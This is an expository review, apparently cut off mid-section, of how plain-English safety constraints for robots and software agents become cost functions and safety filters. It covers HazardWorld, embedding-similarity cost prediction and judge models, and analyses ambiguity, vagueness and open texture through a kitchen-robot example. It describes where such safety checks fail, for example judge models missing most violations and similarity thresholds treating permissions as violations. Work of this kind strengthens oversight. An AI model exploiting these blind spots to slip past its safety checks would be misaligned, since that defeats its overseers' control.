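# Ambiguity and Semantic Error in Natural-Language Safety Conditions for AI Agents

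## How a sentence becomes a safety condition for an agent

An agent here is a robot or program that chooses actions to complete a task. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote an agent's safety conditions in advance as formulas or code. Increasingly, the condition is an ordinary sentence, and a learned model decides whether the agent's behaviour violates it. This is appealing because people who could never write a formula can write a sentence. For example, a nurse might tell a delivery robot to "be quiet around the patient's bed" (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025, *From Words to Safety*). In *LCO* (2026), a method for software agents, a language model drafts the sentences before the agent acts, including "do not delete protected files". A sentence that tells an agent what it must not do, or must keep true, is called a *constraint*.

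A safety condition can fail in two ways. The sentence may be unclear about what it forbids, or it may be clear but the model represents or applies it in a way that no competent reader would accept, which is a *semantic error*. A better model does not fix an unclear sentence, because only the speaker has the missing information. Careful rewording may not help if the model misreads plain English.

As a running example, suppose a cook tells a kitchen robot, "Never put the pan on the mat while it is hot." A person in the kitchen would probably not notice that "it" could refer to the pan or the mat, that "hot" has no sharp boundary and the cook gives no temperature, or that the cook does not say which mat.

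### States, costs and failure sets

Most of the technical work uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, including where the pan is, how warm it is, where the mat lies and what the gripper holds. An *action* is what the agent does next. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through, and a *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task goes well. A *cost function* gives each step a second number for safety, which in the simplest case is 1 if the step violates the constraint and 0 otherwise.

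The standard way to combine the two is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out: find the policy that collects the most reward while its costs stay under given limits. For a constraint *x* in words, the problem is

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ; x)] ≤ d(x)

sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step *t*, R is the reward, C is the cost and d(x) is the limit. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses essentially this form, over a fixed number of steps.

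Suppose a run costs 1 if the robot scorches the mat and 0 if it does not, ignoring discounting. A limit of 0.1 on the average cost then permits one scorched mat in every ten runs. To express "never", the limit must be zero, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore rules out violations.

Control engineers more often start from the *failure set*, the states or trajectories that count as violations under one reading of the constraint. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, describe it with a function h(s) that is negative inside the set. For "avoid the milk box", h is the distance between the robot arm and the box, minus the smallest distance allowed. Their system is a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. Such a filter needs more than the failure set,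 because some states outside it are already lost. A hot pan that has slipped from the gripper above the mat has not landed yet, but it will. The filter therefore estimates, for each state, the best margin that any policy could still maintain:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of h)

Where V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. Both V and the filter depend on h, so if h describes the wrong set of states, the filter will guard the wrong set, and the mathematics will not reveal the error.

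### From intention to judgement

When the robot has only a sentence, the chain that leads to h, or C, begins with the cook's *intended condition*, which is whatever the cook wants ruled out, whether or not the words say it fully. Suppose the cook wants no pan fresh from the stove placed on the plastic mat by the sink, because the last mat melted. Putting that into words already loses the temperature and the choice of mat. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), describes how such losses can lead a planner to satisfy a narrow constraint to the letter and still violate what the user meant.

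Next, a person or system has to choose a reading. If "it" is the pan, a pan straight from the stove on a cool mat is in the failure set. If "it" is the mat, that case is allowed, but a cold pan on a mat that has been lying on a warm hob violates the condition. The second reading is grammatical, but a system that picks it has missed what the cook wanted.

The system then converts the chosen reading into a representation that a machine can compute with, such as a list of numbers, a filled-in form or a formula. This step can introduce semantic errors, such as losing the word "never" or swapping the pan and the mat. Next, *grounding* links the words to objects, places and events in the agent's surroundings. The robot may pick out the wrong mat, or may have no sensor that measures heat. Finally, the system outputs a *safety judgement* that a state, action or trajectory does or does not violate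 the constraint. A wrong judgement is either a *missed violation*, which passes a violation as safe, or a *false alarm*, which flags safe behaviour.

Feng and colleagues built the full process, from instruction to safety filter, for a wheeled robot. The language model GPT-4o turns each instruction into a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. A vision module finds the object in the camera images and marks it on a map. The form and the map define the failure set, and a filter simulates short stretches of driving to check whether the planned movement avoids it. The form requires values even for an instruction like "be extra careful near stairs", so the language model has to supply numbers that the user never gave.

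Feng and colleagues report that in 60 attempts at 12 instructions, the model produced the correct form 52 times without further questions and asked the user to clarify the other eight times. That is a good result on a small set, though it is hard to see what single distance would be correct for "extra careful". Later steps also caused problems. In simulation, the robot respected the two vaguest constraints in every run but reached its goal in only 60% of them. In half of the remaining runs, the vision module made the forbidden area too wide, and in the other half, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a clear path existed.

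Errors at one step also carry into later ones. Feng and colleagues list ambiguous instructions, missed objects and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position as separate causes of an incorrect failure set. Kim and colleagues make the more general point that once the goal or constraint is wrong, every later check runs on the wrong task. A reader therefore cannot tell from a bad final judgement which step failed.

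### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many systems represent the sentence as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a learned model, the *text encoder*, produces from the words. Encoders learn from large amounts of text, using the old idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. CUHK's *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with "oculist" and "eye-doctor". An encoder that has learned these patterns gives similar lists to words and sentences that people use in similar ways.

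The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which treats each list as an arrow in space. It multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Take an invented encoder with only three numbers per sentence:

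- "The pan is hot" becomes (2, 1, 2).
- "The skillet is scalding" becomes (2, 2, 1).
- "The window is open" becomes (1, −2, 0).

For the first two sentences, the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the first and third, the products add up to 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. Doubling every number in a list would not change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. Real embeddings contain far more numbers. The vector in Tabbara and colleagues' filter has 2,048 and combines the sentence with camera images and the position of the robot's joints.

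### Four ways to use the sentence

The most direct use of embeddings is to compare them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to shorten the constraint, then embeds it. A second program uses fixed templates to describe the agent's current situation in words, and the same encoder embeds that description. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings exceeds a fixed threshold, the system records a cost of 1. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the constraint's embedding with an embedding of the trajectory so far, so it can handle conditions that depend on the past, such as "Don't drive car after you drink wine". It trains both encoders on pairs of a trajectory and a constraint that the trajectory violates, so that the embeddings of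 matching pairs end up close together. Neither method requires an engineer to write a cost function for each sentence.

A second option is to feed the embedding into a learned policy or filter, so that the agent's behaviour depends on the sentence without any separate verdict on it. Lou and colleagues do this with their policy as well. Tabbara and colleagues use a filter, partly because they found that adding constraints to the instructions of a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, could have little effect on what the robot did. With the filter, the constraints did affect its behaviour. In a grasping task the robot hit the object that the constraint named in 26% of runs, and touched an unnamed object in 74% when the controller steered towards it. A 26% collision rate is high for a safety device. The training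 signal also came from exact distances in the simulator, so the filter learned to connect short, uniform sentences with failure sets that the researchers had already fixed.

Other systems translate the sentence into *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what holds always, eventually or until something else does. The cook's sentence might become "always: not (pan on mat and pan hot)", which a program can check against a plan. The translation has to commit to one structure, even if the sentence allows several. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example "while avoiding A", which may cover a single subtask or the entire task. A similar approach translates the rule into program code. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model receives a description of the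 cost and writes a Python function that returns 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The prompt also instructs the model to be "a little more conservative" and to count some near-violations as unsafe. This instruction affects the rule's safety margin, but the person who wrote the rule may never see it.

The remaining approach is to ask a *judge model*, a language model that reads a written rule and a case and gives a verdict. Kim and colleagues describe systems in which a second language model acts as the judge, criticising a robot's plan before the robot moves. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models that accept images, using 250 scenes with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the violations, and two of the eleven found no violations. Nearly every model missed more violations than it raised false alarms,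 and a missed violation is the worse error for a safety check.

### HazardWorld and the one-function assumption

Much of this work goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a test environment named HazardWorld. The agent moves on a 13-by-13 grid and sees a 7-by-7 area at a time. It earns reward by collecting a ball, a box and a key. Lava, water and grass are scattered across the grid, and at the start of each episode the agent receives one sentence that makes one of them dangerous.

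Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the 984 sentences. Of these, 432 are budgetary constraints, which limit how often the agent may step on something, 262 are relational constraints, which set a minimum distance from something, and 290 are sequential constraints, which depend on what the agent has touched before. Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of the sentences and tested on the rest.

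Their system has two parts. The first, a *constraint interpreter*, reads the sentence and the visible cells. It outputs a number for the limit and a mask, which is a grid with a 1 in every forbidden cell and a 0 elsewhere. For sequential constraints it also keeps a memory of where the agent has been, so that water can become forbidden once the agent has walked on grass. The researchers trained it on correct masks and limits, which they could calculate because they knew the condition behind every sentence. The second part, a policy network, uses the mask and the limit to choose the agent's moves.

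On budgetary constraints with a limit of zero, the agent earned an average reward of 5.0 and committed 1.9 violations per episode. The same network, trained for reward alone, earned 5.7 and committed 8.0 violations. On sequential constraints, the agent earned 5.1 and committed 1.0 violations. On relational constraints, it committed no violations, but its reward fell to 1.1, barely above the 0.9 earned by an agent that moved at random.

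It is less clear how much language understanding this took. The interpreter labelled 96.1% of cells correctly for budgetary sentences and 91.8% for sequential ones, but a simple baseline that guessed the dangerous terrain from the words in the sentence reached 95.9% and 91.4%. Marking the right cells for these two kinds of sentence therefore mostly required finding the right noun. The interpreter did clearly better than the baseline on relational sentences (81.5% against 65.5%) and at reading off the limit.

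The more consequential choice is Yang and colleagues' assumption that each sentence maps to one cost function. The way they collected the data made this nearly true. Workers saw a condition first, for instance "lava" and "5 times", and then described it in words to another person. An undergraduate later removed sentences that were off topic or did not clearly describe what to avoid. The correct answer is therefore the condition the worker saw, and a model that finds another reasonable reading of the worker's sentence is marked wrong. A few ambiguous sentences seem to have remained. One that the researchers list as valid begins "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once". Some readers would take this to forbid stepping on lava at all, and others to allow one step.

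Training an interpreter requires known correct answers, so the assumption was a sensible place to start, and it has lasted. Lou and colleagues drop the hand-written cost function but still assign exactly one cost function to each constraint, and in Dong and colleagues' formulation the text also determines the cost function. Some newer work on robot instructions starts without this assumption. *CATWAY* (2026) distinguishes a class of ambiguous instructions, which have two or more admissible readings that lead to different actions. The cook's sentence is in this class. It has no single cost function until someone decides what "it" refers to, and even then someone still has to specify a temperature and a mat.

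## When the sentence does not settle what is forbidden

The cook's sentence is unclear in three places. "It" is ambiguous, and if the robot asks what the word refers to, the cook will probably say "the pan", which is what the cook meant all along. The choice of mat is underspecified, and if the robot asks which one, the cook can supply the fact that the sentence left out. "Hot" is vague, and if the robot asks how hot is too hot, the cook may have to invent a number.

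### Ambiguity and how to test for it

A sentence is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct readings. Sennet (2011), in *Ambiguity*, adds that the readings must be legitimate in the language, since one can in principle take a sign to mean just about anything. The ambiguity can come from several places:

- *Lexical* ambiguity comes from a word with more than one meaning. In "Put nothing heavy on the light tray", "light" may describe the tray's weight or its colour.
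- *Attachment* ambiguity comes from a phrase that can belong to two parts of the sentence. "Do not lift the pan with the tongs" may forbid using the tongs, or may forbid lifting the pan that has the tongs in it.
- *Scope* ambiguity concerns how much of the sentence a word such as "not" or "all" governs. "All the burners must not be on" can mean that every burner stays off or that at least one does. A robot that lights three burners out of four violates it only on the stricter reading.
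- *Pronoun* ambiguity comes from a pronoun that can refer to more than one thing, like the cook's "it".

Using "and" and "or" together can also make a condition ambiguous. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) discusses a rule under which an aircraft triggers an alert if it is unfriendly and on an unknown mission or able to reach restricted airspace within five minutes. If "unfriendly" applies to everything after it, a friendly aircraft never triggers an alert, but if it applies only to "on an unknown mission", a friendly aircraft within five minutes of the airspace does.

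A sentence is not ambiguous just because it fits two different situations. Zwicky and Sadock give an example in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*: "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" fits an older sister or a younger one, but that doesn't give "sister" two meanings. A better test they describe is to assert and deny the same words and see whether the result is a contradiction. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense because "dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, whereas "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction.

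The cook's sentence is ambiguous by this test. Suppose the robot has put a pan straight from the stove on a cool mat. One can say, awkwardly but consistently, that the robot put the pan on the mat while it was hot and did not put the pan on the mat while it was hot, if the first "it" means the pan and the second means the mat. The word "mat", however, is only general about materials. Even if the mat was rubber, one cannot consistently say that the robot put the pan on a mat and did not put it on a mat.

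Sennet describes another test, which leaves out the repeated words. In "The first robot put the pan on the mat while it was hot, and so did the second," a listener will take "it" the same way for both robots, and the sentence sounds wrong if one had a hot pan and the other a hot mat. But "The first robot put a pan on a mat, and so did the second" is fine if one mat was rubber and the other straw.

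Rewriting a sentence to make it clearer does not show whether the original was ambiguous or general. Zwicky and Sadock point out that adding a word selects a reading if the sentence was ambiguous and supplies a missing detail if it was general. For example, "the plastic mat" is clearer than "the mat" whether "the mat" was ambiguous or general.

These tests can mislead. Sennet notes that tests that leave out repeated words tend to classify "I" as ambiguous, although it has one meaning and refers to whoever is speaking. Words with closely related senses are also difficult. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* defends the tests against the charge that they fail for such words, but concedes that the tests may be much harder to carry out than people had assumed. Sennet advises trusting the tests in clear cases and running several in doubtful ones, which seems right.

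### Vagueness, underspecification and context

A *vague* word has borderline cases that its meaning does not decide. Berry and colleagues use the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not settle the question. This suggests that we can test for vagueness by collecting all the relevant facts and seeing whether the doubt remains. If the robot knows that the pan is at exactly 55 °C and a competent speaker still hesitates to call it hot, the problem is vagueness.

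The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes an old puzzle about vague words. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, a pan at 200 °C is hot, and cooling it by a tenth of a degree never seems to stop it being hot, yet a pan at 15 °C is plainly not hot. The mathematician Émile Borel thought such questions were badly put if they required a yes or no, and proposed a smooth curve of judgements instead of a sharp step. A cost function that returns only 0 or 1 requires a yes or no.

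*Underspecification* occurs when a sentence has one reading but leaves out a detail needed for the judgement. Suppose a parent of two girls tells a robot, "Keep the medicine away from my daughter." "Daughter" has only one relevant meaning and clearly applies to both girls, but the sentence doesn't specify which one the parent means. A sentence is underspecified if the word applies clearly, and in the same sense, to every candidate, but the judgement still depends on which candidate the speaker has in mind.

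What a sentence forbids can also vary because of *dependence on context*. "Do not come in here until I get back" has one meaning, but the place, the speaker and the time of return change with each use. One can test for this by keeping the words the same and changing who says them and where. If what the sentence forbids changes in a regular way, it depends on context. This is usually harmless if the agent knows the context, but it can combine with the other problems. "The mat" is clear in a kitchen with one mat, but in a kitchen with two, the context may not pick one out, which leaves the sentence underspecified. "Hot" is vague, and it also depends on context, because a hot bath is much cooler than a hot oven.

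### The readings of the cook's sentence

Each way of filling the gaps gives its own failure set. Suppose for now that the kitchen has one mat, and that a reasonable speaker could set the lower limit for "hot" anywhere between 50 and 70 °C. If "it" refers to the pan, the failure set contains every placement in which the pan is hotter than the limit. If "it" refers to the mat, only the mat's temperature counts. The combinations of referent and limit sort cases as follows.

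| Pan | Mat | If "it" is the pan | If "it" is the mat | Forbidden on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 90 °C | violation | violation | every reading |
| 20 °C | 20 °C | safe | safe | no reading |
| 180 °C | 20 °C | violation | safe | some readings |
| 20 °C | 90 °C | safe | violation | some readings |
| 60 °C | 20 °C | depends on the limit | safe | some readings |

Let F₁, F₂, … be the failure sets, one for each reading of the sentence. Cases in the intersection F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … are forbidden on every reading, and cases outside the union F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … are forbidden on none. Cases in the union but not in the intersection are in dispute.

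A second mat adds to the ambiguity. If the kitchen has a plastic mat by the sink and a cork mat on the table, a hot pan on the plastic mat is safe on every reading in which the sentence refers to the cork mat. The only placement forbidden on every reading is a hot pan across both mats while both mats are hot, which the cook is unlikely to see.

The cook meant either the pan or the mat, so there is a fact about whether a pan at 180 °C on a cool mat violates the intended condition. But if the cook never had a temperature limit in mind, there may be no such fact about a pan at 60 °C. Sennet draws a similar distinction in discussing supervaluationism, the theory that a vague word has many precise values at once. The two meanings of an ambiguous word are definitely its meanings, whereas the various limits for "hot" are only acceptable ways of making it more precise.

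The table also shows a drawback of admitting every reading that grammar allows. The case the cook most wants to prevent, a very hot pan on a cool mat, is in dispute only because the list includes the mat reading, which most people would presumably reject at once. The sorting therefore depends on having a good list of readings, and grammar alone does not supply one.

### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

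Software engineers have faced this problem for decades when writing requirements. Almost any long document contains pronouns with several possible referents, and flagging them all would make the few that matter hard to find. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck et al., 2011) therefore separates *nocuous* ambiguity, which different readers resolve differently, from *innocuous* ambiguity, which they all resolve the same way.

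They took 200 pronouns, each with at least two possible referents, from 11 requirements documents and asked 38 computing professionals what the pronouns referred to. At least 13 people judged each pronoun. In "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", which is very close in form to the cook's sentence, seven readers took "it" to be the schema and six the system behaviour. In "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse", every reader chose the prototype, although "this process" was also grammatically possible.

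Yang, de Roeck and colleagues use such counts to classify ambiguities, with a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1. An ambiguity is innocuous if the share of readers who choose one referent is greater than τ, and nocuous otherwise. In another sentence, 12 of 13 readers (92.3%) chose the same referent, so the ambiguity is innocuous at a threshold of 0.8 but nocuous at 0.95. A safety-critical project would choose a high threshold. At 0.9 and above, more than 60% of the 200 cases counted as nocuous.

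That figure covers only pronouns the researchers selected for having competing referents, not pronouns in general. The readers saw only one or two sentences at a time, and people who knew the project might have agreed more often. Some of the disagreement will also have come from carelessness, which is why the researchers recommend a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 in practice. Still, professionals reading ordinary technical English often disagreed about what a single pronoun referred to. People also disagree about how to apply whole rules, which leave more room for disagreement.

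On this account, ambiguity depends on both the text and its readers, so the same sentence can be harmless in one group and harmful in another. Choosing the most popular reading does not solve the problem, because some readers still hold the other one. They may not even know that they disagree, as Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn about customers and software developers. Berry and colleagues say this happens when a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one, and never notices making a choice. A robot that silently settles on the mat reading is in the same position as that reader.

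Readers can also agree on an interpretation that is unsafe. Berry and colleagues recount a rule for a water tank in which the pumps had to stop if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level might be the mean over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) or the minimum. The engineers who built the system assumed the minimum without noticing that there was a choice. But the tank had waves. If the level swings quickly and evenly between 99.5 and 104 metres, the minimum in any four seconds is below 100, so the pumps never stop, although the mean is 101.75.

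Berry and colleagues admit that they also saw no ambiguity at first, since the text did not mention waves. A survey of such readers would have found that they all agreed on a dangerous reading. Berry and colleagues also note that all four readings would be equivalent in still water. So whether an ambiguity does harm depends on the agent's situation as well as on the readers, because the readings must differ in some situation the agent can reach.

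### An argument that some cases will remain undecided

So far the gaps might look like carelessness, which a better writer could avoid. There is an argument that no writer can avoid them completely:

1. A constraint consists of finitely many words.
2. People settled what those words cover by using them, and sometimes defining them, with familiar cases in mind.
3. An agent in an open environment will meet cases that differ from the familiar ones in ways nobody considered.
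4. For some of these cases, neither past use nor the facts of the case determine whether the words apply.
5. So the constraint leaves some of the cases that the agent will meet undecided.

The argument depends little on the constraint's finite length, since a rule as short as "Never pick an odd number" settles infinitely many cases. It depends mostly on the fourth premise, because past use might extend to new cases without trouble.

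The best-known defence of that premise is in a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). Waismann imagines checking the statement that there is a cat next door. The animal looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used "cat" does not settle whether this is a strange cat or a new species. Waismann calls this *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be some object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

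Open texture differs from vagueness. "Gold" is not vague in daily use, but Waismann asks what people would call a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new kind of radiation. With a vague word like "hot", people know in which direction the doubtful cases lie and can draw a line, whereas with open texture they don't know where the next doubt will come from. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when an assumption behind the normal use of a word fails. For example, people could use "mother" without difficulty as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child.

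The phrase "hot pan" relies on an assumption of this kind, that a pan is hot more or less all over. A double-walled pan could hold boiling soup while its underside stayed at room temperature. If a cook had never seen such a pan, nothing in their earlier use of the words would seem to settle whether it is a hot pan, even though neither temperature is borderline.

Some philosophers would dispute the example of gold. They think words for natural kinds refer to whatever science finds to be the thing's underlying nature, so future chemistry would decide the case. Shapiro and Roberts do not take a side on this, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for words for manufactured things, such as "chair" and "table". "Pan" and "mat" are also words of this kind. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning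 from questions about knowledge. Perhaps the word either applies or doesn't in the strange case, and people just cannot tell which. That would matter a great deal to a theory of meaning, but much less to the robot, which cannot get the answer from the sentence either way.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reaches a similar conclusion about rules. He imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart describes a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Invention and nature keep producing new cases of this kind, which supports the third premise. Whoever classifies them has to make a decision that cannot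 be deduced from the rule.

Hart is just as firm that the core exists, because people could not communicate if general words had no standard instances. The argument therefore does not imply that every case is open, or that undecided cases are common. It also fails for an agent in a closed world such as the HazardWorld grid, where no unfamiliar kind of lava will ever appear. A kitchen robot has no such guarantee, although in an ordinary kitchen it might go months without encountering a double-walled pan.

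### Whether context and purpose settle the meaning

One objection is that people settle a sentence's meaning by drawing on the situation and what the speaker is trying to achieve. In many cases they do. Sennet mentions the sentence "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds, but nobody hears it that way. Similarly, anyone who knows that hot pans damage mats will discard the mat reading. Knowing the speaker's purpose can even settle the case of the double-walled pan, because a cool underside is harmless if the cook wants to protect the plastic.

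But the robot has to know the purpose, and the same sentence can serve several purposes. If the cook is worried about the plastic, a pan at 60 °C is probably fine. If the cook is worried about a toddler who can reach the mat, the same pan is dangerous. It would be no safer on the bare counter next to the mat, but the sentence does not mention the counter. Knowing the purpose may also not be enough without background knowledge. In the tank example, engineers who knew that the purpose was to prevent a dangerously high level, but did not know about the waves, would still have chosen the wrong reading.

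A rule's purpose can also conflict with its words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) answered Hart with a counterexample that Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the ban on vehicles was meant to keep out a monument. Schauer summarizes Fuller as holding that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Fuller is right, the sentence alone settles even less than Hart thought, because even the core cases depend on something outside the words.

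Even together, the sentence and its purpose do not seem to settle every case, though a defender of the objection could still argue that they do. Suppose the robot is holding a very hot pan and the only free surfaces are the plastic mat and a new wooden worktop. The cook wanted to avoid damage and may never have considered which of the two to sacrifice. Hart allows that one answer to such a case can be more reasonable than another, but someone still has to decide. Whether the robot should decide, ask, or follow the strictest reading is a separate question.

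### Whether longer rules or a precise language would help

Another response is to write a better rule. Waismann grants that more accurate rules can remove vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The cook could say, "Never put a pan whose underside is above 60 °C on the plastic mat by the sink." This eliminates the pronoun, the vague word and the doubt about the mat, and would be a large improvement for most kitchens.

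A longer rule still leaves gaps, because each addition brings in new words. Berry and colleagues, citing the Oxford English Dictionary, report that the 500 most used English words have an average of 23 meanings each. If the cook adds "unless there is a trivet under it", the new "it" could refer to the mat, and a trivet under the mat would protect nothing. It is also unclear what "underside" means for a pan with feet. Waismann compares the possibilities a description leaves open to a horizon, because some remain however far the description goes.

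A precise number can also be the wrong number. Berry and colleagues say that putting an arbitrary figure on a phrase such as "fast response time" leaves one wondering whether the figure captures the purpose of the requirement. If the plastic softens at 50 °C, the 60 °C rule is unambiguous but still allows the damage the cook wanted to prevent. Berry and colleagues also report the view that striving for a completely unambiguous specification makes every later change more laborious, and requirements always change. For example, a cook who buys a new mat has to remember to change the rule.

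A more radical proposal is to write safety conditions in a formal language instead of English. This removes some ambiguity, since brackets settle which words belong together, as they would in the rule about aircraft. Formalising a sentence can also reveal an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. But someone has to choose a reading before writing the formula, and a translator who has noticed only one reading will formalise it precisely, even if it is not the intended one.

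The symbols also have to refer to something. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* notes that even formal specifications are occasionally ambiguous, either because they are abstract or because they do not identify precisely which things in the world an expression stands for. The formula "always: not (pan on mat and pan hot)" has only one grammatical structure, but someone must still decide which object is the mat and which temperatures make "pan hot" true. Writing "hot" as a symbol does not make the double-walled pan any easier to classify.

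## Why similarity in meaning is not the same as violation

Suppose the cook has cleared up every doubt and now says, "Never put a pan hotter than 60 °C on the plastic mat by the sink." The robot's software still has to decide whether the situation in the kitchen violates this constraint. A simple method is to describe the situation in words and measure how close the description is in meaning to the constraint. This has worked surprisingly well in small test worlds. But it measures whether the two are about the same thing, which they can be even when the situation doesn't violate the constraint.

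### A similarity threshold as a test for violation

The method of Lou and colleagues compares the embedding of the shortened constraint, h_c, with the embedding of a template description of the agent's situation, h_o. GPT-3.5 does the shortening. The predicted cost, ĉ, is

ĉ = 1 if cos(h_c, h_o) > T, and ĉ = 0 otherwise

The researchers choose the threshold T for each environment. It is 0.4 in their version of the HazardWorld grid and 0.55 in SafetyGoal, a simulation in which a robot drives to a target while avoiding one of four kinds of hazard. A similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66° between the two arrows, so the match does not have to be close. A standard algorithm then trains the agent on the predicted costs, without giving it the true ones.

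Before any of this, the researchers adjust the encoder with a *contrastive loss*, which is an error score that training tries to reduce. For two constraints with embeddings h₁ and h₂, it is

L = ½ (Y − cos(h₁, h₂))²

averaged over many pairs. The target Y is 1 if the two constraints forbid the same thing and 0 if they do not. Suppose "Stay out of the lava" and "Lava will burn you" start with a similarity of 0.7. Their loss is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, and training pulls them slightly closer together. If "Stay out of the lava" and "Do not get wet" also start at 0.7, their loss is ½ × 0.7² = 0.245, so training pushes them apart much harder.

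Both sentences in such a pair are constraints. The loss includes no descriptions of situations and no information about which situations violate which constraints. To judge whether a situation violates a constraint, Lou and colleagues also assume that a description similar to the constraint very likely describes something the agent should not have done.

### Prohibitions, permissions and exceptions

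In these test worlds the assumption is close to true. Each constraint gives the agent one kind of thing to avoid, and each description names whatever the agent is touching. If both are about lava, the agent is touching lava when it should not be. This is also why a baseline that only looked for the dangerous noun did so well in Yang and colleagues' original HazardWorld experiments.

The assumption fails once people start saying other kinds of things, as these kitchen examples show:

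| Constraint or permission | Situation | About the same thing? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never put a hot pan on the mat. | A hot pan is on the mat. | yes | yes |
| You may put a hot pan on the mat. | A hot pan is on the mat. | yes | no |
| Never put a hot pan on the mat without a trivet. | A hot pan is on a trivet on the mat. | yes | no |
| Always keep the lid on the hot pan. | The lid is on the hot pan. | yes | no |
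| Never damage anything in the kitchen. | A hot pan is on the plastic mat. | barely | yes |

The trivet example is especially awkward because the safe placement may well score higher than the dangerous one. A description that mentions the trivet has more in common with the constraint than one that leaves it out. Similarly, the situation that best matches "always keep the lid on" is the one in which the robot obeys it. The last row shows the opposite error, a violation that is missed because the constraint and the description share hardly any words or subject matter.

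A different threshold would not necessarily help. Suppose an encoder gives a prohibition and the corresponding permission a similarity of 0.98, the value that *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports for one pair of nearly identical sentences after negating one of them. That is an angle of about 11°. If a description has a similarity of 0.6 with the prohibition, an angle of about 53°, then its angle with the permission can be at most 53° + 11°. Its similarity with the permission is therefore at least

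0.6 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.20 ≈ 0.43

With T at 0.4, the system records a violation in both cases. A higher threshold could separate the two sentences for this description only if it fell between their scores, and the permission might have the higher score.

*SparseCL* (2024), a paper on searching for documents that contradict each other, argues more generally that similarity is transitive, meaning that two texts which both resemble a third also resemble each other, whereas contradiction does not work this way. For example, "The shop is open" and "The shop is open for business" both contradict "The shop is closed", but they agree with each other. Strictly speaking, cosine similarity is not transitive either, since small angles can add up to a large one. Even so, one cannot simply train an encoder to put contradictory sentences next to each other, because sentences that agree would end up there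 too.

Fine-tuning could still separate the embeddings of permissions from those of prohibitions if the training pairs included permissions. Lou and colleagues' training target only records whether two constraints forbid the same thing. If every sentence in the collection forbids something, the encoder doesn't have to learn to distinguish forbidding from allowing.

### How much the shortening step does

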